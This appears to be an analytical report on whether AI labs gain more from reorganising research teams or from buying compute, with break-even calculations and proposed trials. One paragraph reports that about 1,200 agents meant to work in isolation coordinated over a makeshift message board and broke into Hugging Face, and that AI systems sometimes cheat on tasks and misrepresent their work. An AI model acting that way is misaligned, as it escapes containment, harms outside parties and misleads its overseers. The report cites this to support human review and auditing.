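A model could also include delays. If improvements wait two months for approval before going into the next AI model, a laboratory whose algorithms add 7.1 ECI points a year stays about 1.2 points behind where it would be without the wait. Removing the delay would give a one-time gain of those 1.2 points. If progress were twice as fast, the same delay would leave the laboratory about 2.4 points behind. But reorganisation can't remove every delay, because large training runs take months.

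Outside forecasting, Fourie's *AI and the Research Team* models the size of research teams directly. AI makes research cheaper, so laboratories expand, but it also takes over tasks from team members. In the model, teams first grow and then shrink as AI improves, so an arrangement designed for today's teams would go out of date. However, team size is a result of the model, and the model does not estimate how much capability a better arrangement would add.

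### Research labour bought as computing power

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers a developer could run on its chips. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and AI agents have used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with time limits of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models, and that all of OpenAI's inference compute would be available, including the share that now serves customers.

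A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it between the next training run, experiments and AI researchers.

The share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1 per cent or less. If AI researchers took an average of 2 per cent of research spending over those months, a 100-fold increase in their number would have raised total research effort by only about 10 per cent (0.02 × ln 100 = 0.09). Tripling staff and experimental compute every year would have raised it by more than 70 per cent in the same period. Better models would add to the 10 per cent, but research effort still seems to have risen much less than the share of compute.

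Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than human ones. New copies start with the same knowledge and can read each other's code and experiment records without training. They also don't leave to found a competitor, as several of Google's researchers did. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. A laboratory that runs thousands of agents would therefore still have to organise them, for example by assigning them different approaches to the same problem.

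### When human review becomes scarce

If people must approve what AI researchers do, their time could eventually limit the whole laboratory. In Tadepalli's model, research output can't exceed a ceiling, however much compute the laboratory has for AI researchers:

highest possible output = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the output of the same people without AI, α is the share of work that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, but the ceiling depends heavily on σ.

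| Work that only people can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times L | 6 times L |
| 10% | 10 times L | 370 times L |
| 5% | 20 times L | 2,200 times L |

If review makes up 10 per cent of research work, a reorganisation that lets people review 20 per cent faster would raise a laboratory's output by about 2 per cent without AI. If AI did everything else and had ample computing power, the same change would raise output by the full 20 per cent. A rule that halved the amount of work people had to review would double the ceiling at σ = 0 and raise it about sixfold at σ = 0.61. In the model, α depends only on technology, but in practice it also depends on which decisions a laboratory chooses to leave to people.

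Further automation could make such a reorganisation pointless. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of task AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. If that length doubles every 131 days, the pace METR measured from 2023, human-only work would fall from 10 per cent to less than 1 per cent of the total within a year. Chan and colleagues argue that hard-to-automate tasks need not stop an acceleration if automation spreads fast enough. They cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March.

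This argument assumes that people keep only the tasks that are too long for AI. But a laboratory may still want a person to decide whether an agent should have internet access, even if the decision takes only ten minutes. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They also report that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. To reduce such risks, they suggest that governments consider placing independent auditors inside AI companies, which would add human review.

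## When reorganisation is cheaper than more computing power

None of the forecasting models includes the cost of reorganising a laboratory, but a simple rule can compare it with the cost of more computing power. Several of the inputs below are invented, so the results illustrate how the comparison works and don't estimate what any real laboratory would gain.

### A break-even rule for a developer

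Suppose a developer spends B dollars a year on research. If it divides the money well between chips and people, and doubling both doubles research effort, one per cent more effort costs one per cent of the budget. Another dollar therefore raises effort by a fraction 1/B. Raising effort by a fraction m costs m × B a year, and keeping it there for T years costs m × B × T. A reorganisation that achieves the same gain is cheaper if:

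m × B × T > full cost of the reorganisation

TechSpot reports that OpenAI's research and development budget for 2025 was about $19 billion. Suppose a reorganisation cut research output by 10 per cent for six months, then made research 2 per cent more productive for two years. The disruption would cost 0.10 × 19 × 0.5, or $0.95 billion, and the gain would be worth 0.02 × 19 × 2, or $0.76 billion, so the company would end up worse off. To cover the disruption alone, the productivity gain over those two years would have to exceed 0.95 / (19 × 2), or 2.5 per cent.

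That 2.5 per cent is the same whether the laboratory spends $19 million or $19 billion, because either way it loses a twentieth of a year's research and has two years to recover it. If chip prices stay constant, their level affects the figure only when the laboratory also spends money on the reorganisation, for example on severance or new software.

Cunningham and colleagues assume by convention that doubling all inputs doubles effort, because they can account for duplicated work in the next step, from effort to better algorithms. If doubling effort speeds up progress by only 41 per cent, the same discount applies whether the extra effort comes from chips or from better organisation. But a reorganisation that prevents duplication improves the step from effort to algorithms itself. In this example, making progress 2 per cent faster that way would be worth about 4 per cent more effort.

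The assumption that the laboratory divides its money well is harder to defend. Tadepalli assumes that a developer allocates labour and compute to produce as much research as possible, so no other allocation would produce more. The break-even rule assumes only that the split between chips and people is right, even if the laboratory organises them badly. If the split is wrong too, the price of effort changes. One critic guesses that doubling Anthropic's chips would multiply its research by only 1.18. If so, effort bought with chips costs about three times as much as under the rule. The 2 per cent gain would then be worth about $2.3 billion in chips, but replacing the output lost to disruption would also cost three times as much.

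### Gains in level and gains in growth

Over several years, both options have to be set against how fast research is growing anyway. If research effort triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the head start from a lasting gain m is:

time gained in years = ln(1 + m) / ln 3

A lasting 10 per cent gain is worth about 32 days of growth. Even a reorganisation that doubled research effort would put the laboratory only 7.6 months ahead.

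These gains raise the laboratory's effort to 10 per cent above its old path without changing its growth rate, so effort still triples every year. If the reorganisation also made effort grow a tenth faster, 3.35-fold a year instead of threefold, the percentage lead would keep widening.

| Time after the change | Lead from a 10% gain in level | Lead from 10% faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% (32 days) | 12% (37 days) |
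| 3 years | 10% (32 days) | 39% (110 days) |
| 5 years | 10% (32 days) | 73% (183 days) |

Most reorganisations probably raise only the level, because a laboratory can make a change such as abolishing an approval committee only once. A reorganisation that reduces duplicated work could raise growth, because it saves more as the laboratory expands. A gain in level could also raise growth indirectly if a better model brings in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues think this already happens at individual firms, but add that outside investors finance most of what laboratories spend. A slightly better model therefore need not lead to a proportionally larger chip order.

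Buying chips once doesn't raise the growth rate either. Under the growth equation from the forecasting models, a laboratory that rents enough extra chips and staff to raise effort by 10 per cent for a year ends that year about 0.4 ECI points ahead. A year later the lead is only 0.14 points, because ordinary progress has overtaken most of the extra discoveries. These discoveries can also go out of date. Whitfill and Wu point out that algorithms that suited GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4.

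Computing power contributes to growth year after year because developers keep paying more for it. If a $19 billion research budget triples annually, buying another 10 per cent of effort costs $1.9 billion in the first year, $5.7 billion in the second and $17.1 billion in the third. A reorganisation with a lasting gain of 10 per cent would provide the same extra effort without further payments, but it would have to work just as well in the third year, when research effort is nine times as large.

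If research effort grew faster, any one-off gain in its level would save less time. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the company may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. If research effort grew ninefold a year, a 10 per cent gain would save only 16 days.

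### Which assumptions move the crossover

The table below starts from the same $19 billion laboratory and adds $190 million for managers' time, severance and new software. The disruption lasts six months and is followed by two years of gains. The total cost is $1.14 billion, so the reorganisation must raise research effort by at least 3 per cent to be cheaper than buying the same increase. Each row changes one assumption.

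| Change in assumption | Gain needed to break even | Option it favours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | – |
| Budget is a tenth as large, with the same $190 million in direct costs | 7.5% | Compute |
| Gain lasts one year | 6.0% | Compute |
| Gain starts six months late, and the plan ends on the same date | 4.0% | Compute |
| Reorganisation has a 50% chance of achieving nothing | 6.0% | Compute |
| Same risk, and reversing a failure causes the same disruption again | 8.5% | Compute |
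| Chips must be ordered ahead, so extra effort costs 50% more for the first 18 months | 3.4% | Compute |
| Chips become 30% more cost-effective each year | 3.7% | Compute |
| Chip prices rise by 30% a year | 2.4% | Reorganisation |
| Research effort triples every year | 0.6% | Reorganisation |
| Growth in effort slows to 1.3-fold a year | 2.1% | Reorganisation, but less than when effort triples |
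| Rivals copy the gain after one year, and only the lead matters | 6.0% | Compute |
| σ is 0.71 and compute per researcher has grown tenfold | People 4% more productive, instead of 6% | Reorganisation that saves people's time |
| σ is 2.58 and compute per researcher has grown tenfold | People 16% more productive, instead of 6% | Compute |

The rows on chip prices assume that chips make up two-thirds of research spending. The last two rows assume that labour and compute start with equal weights and that labour stays fixed. These two rows cover only reorganisations that save people's time. The effect of σ is reversed for reorganisations that get more out of experiments.

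Growth has the largest effect. In a laboratory that triples its effort every year, reorganising disrupts a small amount of research now and improves a much larger amount later. A laboratory that expects to grow should therefore reorganise early, if it can find an arrangement that will still suit it when it is many times larger. The 0.6 per cent reflects only capability at the end of the plan. A company that needs the best model next spring would care more about the months it loses at the start.

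When computing power grows more slowly, a reorganisation must bring a larger gain to make up for its disruption, because the laboratory grows less afterwards. But a 10 per cent gain is then equivalent to more days of growth, at 133 days when effort grows 1.3-fold a year compared with 32 days when it triples. If a shortage of chips or electricity causes the slowdown, the laboratory may be unable to buy the extra effort at any reasonable price, which favours reorganisation. If the cause is that customers lose interest in AI, chips should become cheaper, which shifts the comparison towards computing power.

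A shortage of chips favours changes that don't interrupt research and makes disruptive ones riskier. For a reorganisation that costs $190 million but causes no disruption, the gain needed falls from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent. The gain needed in the table, which includes disruption, rises from 3.0 to 3.4 per cent, even though a laboratory can change its approval rules this week but has to order most of its computing power 12 to 18 months ahead. It rises because the disruption comes first, when replacing lost research is most expensive, while half of the gain comes after chips have returned to their normal price.

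The 50 per cent premium is invented, but Anthropic's accounts show that buying at short notice is expensive. According to Rijo, short-term contracts were one of the main reasons the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, adds that the company plans to replace these contracts with cheaper long-term capacity from its own dedicated infrastructure. The premium may therefore be temporary.

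Existing orders for computing power limit how much money a reorganisation can save. A software entrepreneur quoted by Observer calculated that a 7 per cent cut in compute spending would have erased Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026. A reorganisation that freed 7 per cent of the chips would have had the same effect only if Anthropic could have returned them or used them to serve paying customers. Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI is worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Tom's Hardware reports that either side can end it on 90 days' notice once its initial periods expire in early 2027. But under most of its other large contracts, Anthropic would have to keep paying for the freed chips and find another use for them.

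A laboratory could reduce the risk of failure by first reorganising a tenth of its teams. Suppose it waits a year for the results and expands the change only if it works, which again has a 50 per cent chance. The trial avoids most of the loss from a failure, but if the plan ends on the same date, the other teams miss a year of gains, and the gain needed stays at 6.0 per cent. If the gain would otherwise last four years, a trial lowers the gain needed from 3.0 to 2.1 per cent. Trials are therefore more useful for arrangements that should last than for those that the next generation of AI may make obsolete.

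Copying by rivals matters only to a laboratory that cares about its lead. It affects both options, since rivals can also copy an algorithm that a laboratory found by renting more chips. If organisational methods spread between laboratories as slowly as they did between Indian weaving firms, copying would reduce the value of extra chips more than the value of reorganisation.

### Does compute always win?

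The case for always buying compute first rests on three premises:

1. General methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human ingenuity.
2. Computing power keeps getting cheaper and more plentiful.
3. A reorganisation brings a one-off gain, which growing computing power soon dwarfs.

The premise about general methods comes from Sutton's essay, which compares ways of writing programs. His argument against building human knowledge of chess or grammar into models doesn't apply to a manager deciding which team gets the chips. If Sutton is right, good organisation may even matter more, because someone has to stop small projects from using the chips that a large training run needs.

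Computing power has become much cheaper over the long run, but not in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rental prices had risen since January by 160 per cent for Nvidia's H200 chip, 120 per cent for the newer B200 and 35 per cent for the older H100. Even six-year-old A100 chips cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies and may have an interest in showing strong demand, but cloud companies' own prices have also risen. Nebius raised its hourly price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

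More chips also require more money. The Understanding AI article *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* calculates that Anthropic's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has agreed to spend on compute. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. If a developer's revenue grows much more slowly than it bet on, it could be left with chips it can't afford and too little money to pay its researchers.

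Years of growth in computing power raise AI capability far more than a typical reorganisation does, but they also cost far more. Comparing the two therefore gives little guidance on how to spend the next dollar. A single purchase of chips also looks small beside ten years of rising budgets.

The break-even rule compares a reorganisation with buying more research, but a developer can also spend the money on a larger final training run, and there the case for compute is stronger. If OpenAI's $10.59 billion in payments to Microsoft all went on R&D compute in 2025, and a tenth of that paid for final runs, doubling those runs would cost about $1.1 billion. At the usual slope, that would add 4.5 ECI points. The reorganisation in the table costs about the same, but a 3 per cent gain in research effort eventually adds only about 0.2 points. To match the larger run, a reorganisation would have to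 double research effort permanently, which would take more than four successive gains of 17 per cent, the gain seen in the weaving plants.

These numbers favour compute so heavily that it is puzzling why developers still use most of their research compute for experiments. A laboratory that divides its compute nine to one between experiments and the final run could double the run by moving a ninth of its experimental chips. If a commenter's guess of 0.43 for the elasticity to experimental compute is right, research effort would fall by about 5 per cent, and the laboratory would eventually lose 0.3 points as a result. It would gain about 4 points without buying a chip, and the change would count as reorganisation. Developers probably hold back because a larger model costs more to serve, and perhaps because the slope overstates the gain. They may also be running too many experiments, but outsiders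 don't have the data to tell.

### Is organisation the cheap lever?

People who expect more from reorganisation rely on a different set of premises:

1. Laboratories waste a large share of their researchers' time and chips.
2. Managers can find the waste and remove it.
3. Doing so costs little beyond the managers' own time.
4. The gain lasts.

Judging by the accounts of former Google researchers, some compute is probably wasted, but nobody has published a measurement of how much. The large share of compute that goes to experiments is weak evidence of waste, because a failed experiment isn't wasted if it stops the laboratory from making the same mistake in a run that costs a hundred times as much.

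Managers can overlook waste that would be profitable to remove, so they won't necessarily have removed it already. The owners of the weaving plants and the founders of start-ups both missed profitable changes until someone showed them what to do. But AI laboratories have no tested examples to follow, and their managers can also mistake useful work for waste. TechSpot reports that OpenAI shut down its video model Sora in 2026 while its leaders signalled a tighter focus on tools for developers and businesses. The shutdown presumably freed chips for coding models, but nobody knows what the company would have learned from more work on video.

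The claim that reorganisation costs little is the weakest part of the argument. In the example above, lost research costs five times as much as severance, software and managers' time combined, yet it hardly appears in the accounts. Managers who expect reorganisation to be cheap may also give up when productivity dips at the start of the J-curve.

The gains from a reorganisation can last, as they partly did in the weaving plants, but not if managers keep reorganising, as Meta did in 2025.

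The argument works much better for small changes. If a $19 billion laboratory spends $10 million on software that stops failing experiments early without interrupting anyone's work, the software needs to raise research effort by only 0.03 per cent over two years to be worthwhile. Few chip purchases could match that. But stopping failing experiments a little sooner can't double a laboratory's capability, and a director with another $5 billion to spend would soon run out of similar changes to make and have to buy chips or hire people.

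### Why it may be best to buy both

Under the break-even rule, a reorganisation is worth m × B × T, so its value rises with the budget. A 3 per cent gain over two years is worth $1.14 billion to a laboratory that spends $19 billion a year, and twice that if the budget doubles. Reorganisation can also make extra computing power more useful. If a laboratory can coordinate only a limited number of projects, as Trammell suggests, extra chips add little until the laboratory changes how it divides up the work.

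Growth can also force a laboratory to reorganise. Anthropic's headcount rose by about 170 per cent in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, while its compute spending over the first nine months was 4.3 times that of a year earlier. With 2.7 times as many people, there are about seven times as many pairs who might need to talk to each other. An arrangement that worked for 2,000 employees is unlikely to work unchanged for 5,300. Part of the cost of reorganising should therefore be counted as a cost of hiring more people and buying more chips, and keeping the old structure has a cost too.

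A laboratory could order chips first and reorganise while waiting for them. If new capacity takes at least a year to arrive, a six-month disruption could be over before then. Reorganising early would also cost less if research spending keeps growing. OpenAI's R&D spending grew 2.5-fold between 2024 and 2025. After another year of such growth, a 10 per cent loss for six months would cost about $2.3 billion, compared with $0.95 billion before.

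This timing also has risks. The laboratory has to commit to the chips before it knows whether the new arrangement works, and it may reorganise while experienced researchers are training recruits. If reorganising and training together cut output by 20 per cent instead of 10 for six months, the gain needed to break even rises from 3.0 to 5.5 per cent. A director who expects this overlap could start with less disruptive changes, such as to how teams share chips, and leave reporting lines alone until the recruits have settled in.

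## How the comparison could be tested

To use the break-even rule, a director has to know how much research a given change adds, but so far can only guess. The best way to find out, and the most expensive, is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which teams get more chips, more staff or a new way of working. Ho and Whitfill propose giving teams random compute budgets, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising labour as well as experimental compute. A test of reorganisation would also have to vary how the teams work.

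### A trial with three changes at once

A *factorial* trial tests several changes on the same teams. Suppose a laboratory has 160 research teams and randomly assigns each team one option from every row of this table.

| Input | One half of the teams | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10 researchers | 15 researchers |
| Chips | Half the usual allocation | One and a half times the usual allocation |
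| Way of working | A central committee approves each experiment | The team starts its own experiments |

The options combine in eight ways, with 20 teams for each. The laboratory measures the effect of chips by comparing the 80 teams that have more chips with the 80 that have fewer. It can use the same 160 teams to measure the effects of staff and of the new rules, whereas three separate trials of the same precision would need 480 teams. It can also test whether the new rules help more when a team has more chips.

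The gain in algorithmic efficiency is a better outcome to measure than the number of experiments or papers, which would reward activity. At the end, each team hands over its improvements to the training method. Evaluators who don't know how the team worked then train a model to the same benchmark score with and without those improvements. If the usual method takes 1,000 chip-hours and the improved one takes 800, the gain is 1.25-fold. The evaluators should repeat the test at several model sizes, because some algorithms help only at large scale. Ho and Whitfill point out that a test at frontier scale needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

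The trial must also last long enough to show the gains from reorganisation. Suppose a new way of working cuts output by 10 per cent for six months and then raises it by 17 per cent. A six-month trial would show only the loss. After one year the teams would be ahead by 3.5 per cent of a normal year's output, and after two years by about 20 per cent. Extra chips help almost immediately, so a short trial would favour computing power. Eighteen months to two years seems reasonable, although AI agents may have changed everyone's work by then.

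### How many teams a trial needs

A standard formula gives the number of teams on each side of a comparison:

teams per side = 15.7 × (s / d)²

Here d is the gain the laboratory wants to detect, and s is the standard deviation of output between teams, both as percentages of average output. The constant 15.7 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gain of size d and a 5 per cent chance of reporting an effect when there is none.

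If s is 50 per cent, the laboratory needs about 136 teams on each side to detect a gain of 17 per cent, the figure from the Indian weaving plants. It can roughly halve that number by measuring each team's output before the trial and adjusting for lasting differences between teams. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.7 between a team's earlier and later output, which multiplies the number needed by 1 − 0.7², or 0.51.

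| True gain | Total teams needed | Total if earlier output is known |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8,700 | 4,400 |
| 17% | 270 | 140 |
| 35% | 64 | 33 |
| 50% | 31 | 16 |

If half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees did research in teams of ten, the company would have about 265 teams. With that many, it could detect a gain as large as the one in the weaving plants, but not the 3 per cent gain that the example reorganisation of a $19 billion laboratory needs to break even. A trial could therefore miss many reorganisations that are worth their cost. Testing whether the new rules work better with more chips would require four times as many teams as testing for a simple effect of the same size.

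If the elasticity is 0.43, doubling a team's chips would raise its output by 35 per cent. But at Anthropic's spending in early 2026, each of 265 teams would use about $40 million of research compute a year, so doubling the chips of 70 teams for 18 months would cost about $4.2 billion. The design above avoids that cost by moving chips between teams. With the same elasticity, teams with extra chips would produce 19 per cent more than usual and teams with fewer would produce 26 per cent less. About 40 teams would be enough to detect that gap, though their average output would fall by 3 per cent.

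Ideas will spread between teams, and if a team under the old rules copies a discovery from a team under the new ones, the trial will understate the benefit of the new rules. The laboratory could instead assign whole groups of related teams to the same rules, but related teams tend to have good and bad years together, so the trial would need more teams. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.4, from 140 to 196. The example has only 160.

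Teams may also work harder simply because managers are watching a new scheme. To offset this, a laboratory could ask its control teams to review their rules without changing them, much as the weaving trial and the start-up experiment gave their control groups some help. Rare discoveries are harder to deal with, because one team that finds the next Transformer could outweigh the other 159. Giving that result less weight in the analysis would remove the information the director most wants.

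A laboratory can randomly assign approval rules, team sizes and chip budgets to its teams, but some changes can't be tested in a randomised trial. A merger with a rival, for example, can't be limited to half of the teams.

### AI agents in place of staff

Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of human labour to save money. A laboratory could set 400 groups of agents the same research problem and give each group one random budget for tokens and another for experiments. In half the groups, one agent would approve the others' experiments, and in the rest, every agent would run its own. At $5,000 a group, the test would cost $2 million.

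Agents have other advantages as subjects. Each group starts fresh, so ideas can't leak between groups. Tokens and experiments have a price in dollars, which makes capability per dollar easy to calculate. The laboratory can also vary budgets a hundredfold, which no director would do with human teams, and the elasticity of substitution matters most over such large changes.

However, agents don't resign over a new reporting line or take months to settle in, so the test leaves out most of the disruption a reorganisation causes, and its results would be a better guide to organising agents than people. The test would also work best on problems where a computer can check the answer, and even on those, METR's agents soon stopped finding improvements.

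### Asking managers

The easiest test that Cunningham and colleagues propose is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. Suppose a manager answers 1.4 times, 1.3 times and 1.9 times. If the elasticity of substitution were 1, the answer for both would be 1.4 × 1.3, or 1.82. The manager's answer of 1.9 is higher, which implies that researchers and compute are complements. An answer below 1.82 would imply that they are substitutes.

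Managers would have to estimate very precisely for this to work. With equal weights and constant returns, doubling the researchers multiplies research effort by 1.38 if σ is 0.71 and by 1.47 if σ is 2.58. Asking about ten times as many researchers would separate the two cases much better, since the multipliers should be 2.4 and 4.6. But hardly any manager has seen a team grow tenfold without extra chips.

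To cover reorganisation, the survey also needs to have managers estimate how much more progress the same people would make with the same chips under the best arrangement the managers can think of, and what the change would cost. Researchers should give estimates too, because managers may not want to admit that they run their teams badly.

Questions about real projects may get better answers than abstract ones. In the interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, researchers picked a significant project of their own that had lasted at least a month, then discussed how much faster it would have gone with abundant AI workers who could do everything a person can do at a computer, 30 times as fast. The questions should also distinguish faster work from faster progress, since at least two respondents seem to have confused them in a small survey on how much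 AI already speeds up algorithmic progress.

### What AI researchers have answered so far

No published survey appears to have put these questions to managers at the leading developers, but researchers have answered related ones. In 2022, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues asked more than 500 AI researchers in the United States what they would spend the extra money on first if their project's budget doubled (*Resource Democratization*, 2024). About 52 per cent would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would buy computing power, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

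This is close to a question about the next dollar, but two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked at universities, where many use computers their employer already owns. The survey also predates ChatGPT's release. Researchers who already used a lot of computing power worried more about running short of it, so managers at OpenAI or Anthropic might well answer differently. Fifty-nine per cent of respondents strongly agreed that more compute had driven the past decade's progress, but only 40 per cent strongly agreed that it would drive the next decade's. The share for better algorithms rose from 31 to 53 per cent.

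A 2023 survey seems to point the other way. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports how much slower researchers thought AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of each of five inputs. They thought a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. But the question treated the inputs unequally. It halved researcher effort directly, but halved the fall in computing costs on a logarithmic scale. If costs had fallen 100-fold, respondents had to imagine a tenfold fall, which would have left computing ten times as expensive. Many also answered exactly 0 or 100 per cent, which suggests that they misunderstood the question.

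In an older survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), 51.2 per cent of participants thought that unlimited computing power would at least double the speed of AI research. The others expected less than a doubling, so they presumably thought that a shortage of people or ideas would soon hold progress back. Gelles and colleagues note that this survey had no matching question about talent.

### Natural experiments

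Sometimes an outside event changes one laboratory's chips or organisation but not another's. Suppose the affected laboratory slows from 15 ECI points a year to 11, while an unaffected one slows from 15 to 14. The event's estimated effect is a loss of three points a year, assuming both laboratories would otherwise have slowed by the same amount.

A chip shortage gives the best comparison when it happens because a data centre opens late for reasons unrelated to the laboratory, such as a delayed grid connection. Laboratories whose data centres opened on time can then serve as the comparison group. But the affected laboratory can rent chips elsewhere at a higher price, and then the shortage affects its costs more than its research. It will also protect its most important projects from the shortage.

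Shortages within one company allow a closer comparison. When Google paused some research projects in 2024 to free chips for Gemini, other projects kept their chips. Managers presumably paused the projects they considered least promising, so simply comparing the two groups would make the pause look more harmful than it was. If managers had ranked every project and paused those below a cutoff, a researcher could compare projects just above the cutoff with those just below it.

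American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and developers of similar size in other countries could serve as a comparison group. However, Chinese developers may have stockpiled chips, rented them abroad or trained on the outputs of stronger American models. They also differ from the comparison group in funding and pay. Since the controls apply to the whole country at once, studying twenty Chinese firms provides less evidence than studying twenty firms affected independently.

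A researcher could compare a merged laboratory with ones that stayed separate, such as OpenAI and Anthropic when Google combined its two laboratories. It would be hard to isolate the merger's effect this way, because companies choose when to merge, often after a rival has overtaken them, and tend to change budgets and priorities at the same time. Within the merged laboratory, a researcher could compare groups that got a new manager with groups that kept the old one. A forced move, like that of the Paris scientists during asbestos removal, gives a fairer test because its timing is unrelated to the research.

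A study could compare teams that suddenly lost a leading researcher with similar teams that kept theirs. People tend to leave failing projects, which exaggerates the harm from their departure, but rivals also hire from teams that have just succeeded. Studying only departures caused by illness or a family move would avoid most of this bias. It would still show only what the researcher contributed, which a study of reorganisation has to separate from the effect of how well the laboratory is organised.

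Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether software advances come mostly from laboratories with a lot of computing power or from the same researchers repeatedly. Tracking researchers who change employers would help test this. If someone's output falls after a move to a laboratory with fewer chips, the cause could be the chips or the new organisation. A fall after a move between laboratories with the same compute per researcher would be stronger evidence that the cause was the organisation or the loss of former colleagues.

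### What developers could publish

Developers already have much of the missing evidence in their own records. The most useful figures on the list that Cunningham and colleagues drew up are:

- yearly research spending on people, experimental compute, inference compute and data
- the number of researchers, counted separately from engineers and broken down by seniority
- experimental compute by area of research
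- inference compute used for research, for which they found no data on spending shares
- the training compute of models released since 2024, including post-training

Spending figures also have to be adjusted with a price index, because computing gets cheaper while wages do not. Suppose a developer's research spending triples in a year, with two-thirds going on compute that has become 30 per cent more cost-effective and the rest on staff whose pay has risen by 10 per cent. Its research effort has then grown about 3.5-fold.

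If Whitfill and Wu had yearly figures for experimental compute, they could drop their assumption that it is always a third of training compute, and they might resolve their conflicting estimates. A developer that wants to hide its totals could publish each series as an index starting at 100, along with the share of its spending that goes to each input.

None of these figures measures organisation. To measure it, developers could publish how long a typical experiment waits for approval and then for chips, how often teams repeat each other's work, and the dates of major reorganisations. Outsiders could then check whether algorithms improved faster after waits got shorter.

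### Forecasts that can be scored

Forecasts are the weakest test because many other things affect AI progress, but they take little effort and require each side to commit to a prediction in advance. A common way to score them is by squared error, where lower is better. If an event happens, someone who gave it a 70 per cent chance scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, and someone who gave it 20 per cent scores 0.64. LEAP, the panel behind *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, already runs monthly surveys of AI scientists, economists and people with strong forecasting records, and could add questions like those below.

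Conditional questions can also show what forecasters think matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study on whether AI could soon make six years of progress in two. AI forecasting experts gave this a median chance of 20 per cent, and generalists with strong records gave it 8 per cent. The generalists' estimate rose to 18 per cent in a scenario where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. The same panel could estimate next year's progress if developers' compute doubles and if it quadruples.

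**Can a developer with few chips keep up?** On 31 December 2027, will any developer that had at most a quarter of the largest developer's computing power a year earlier have a model within four ECI points of the best? Epoch AI's estimates could settle this. At 6.5 points per natural log unit of training compute, a model trained with a quarter of the compute should be nine points behind. Finding no such developer would favour computing power, while finding one would favour organisation and ideas, unless it had copied the leader.

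**Did Google's 2026 reorganisation help?** Take the ECI gain of Google's best model from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027, and subtract the average gain of OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. Then subtract what growth in computing power predicts:

6.5 × ln(Google's compute growth / average growth of the other two)

If Google's computing power triples and the others' quadruples, this term is −1.9, so Google would beat the prediction by 1.9 points just by keeping pace. A remainder of at least three points would favour reorganisation, and a remainder below one point would favour computing power. The question must also specify how compute is measured. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Using one measure for Google and the other for its rivals would move the prediction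 by 3.7 points.

Forecasters could be asked whether extra chips or a new way of working will have saved more training compute per dollar after 18 months, if a developer publishes a randomised comparison of the two by 31 December 2029. The dollar figure must include lost research as well as direct costs. Forecasters would be scored only if such a trial appeared, but their answers would show beforehand how large an effect each side expects, and so how many teams the trial would need.
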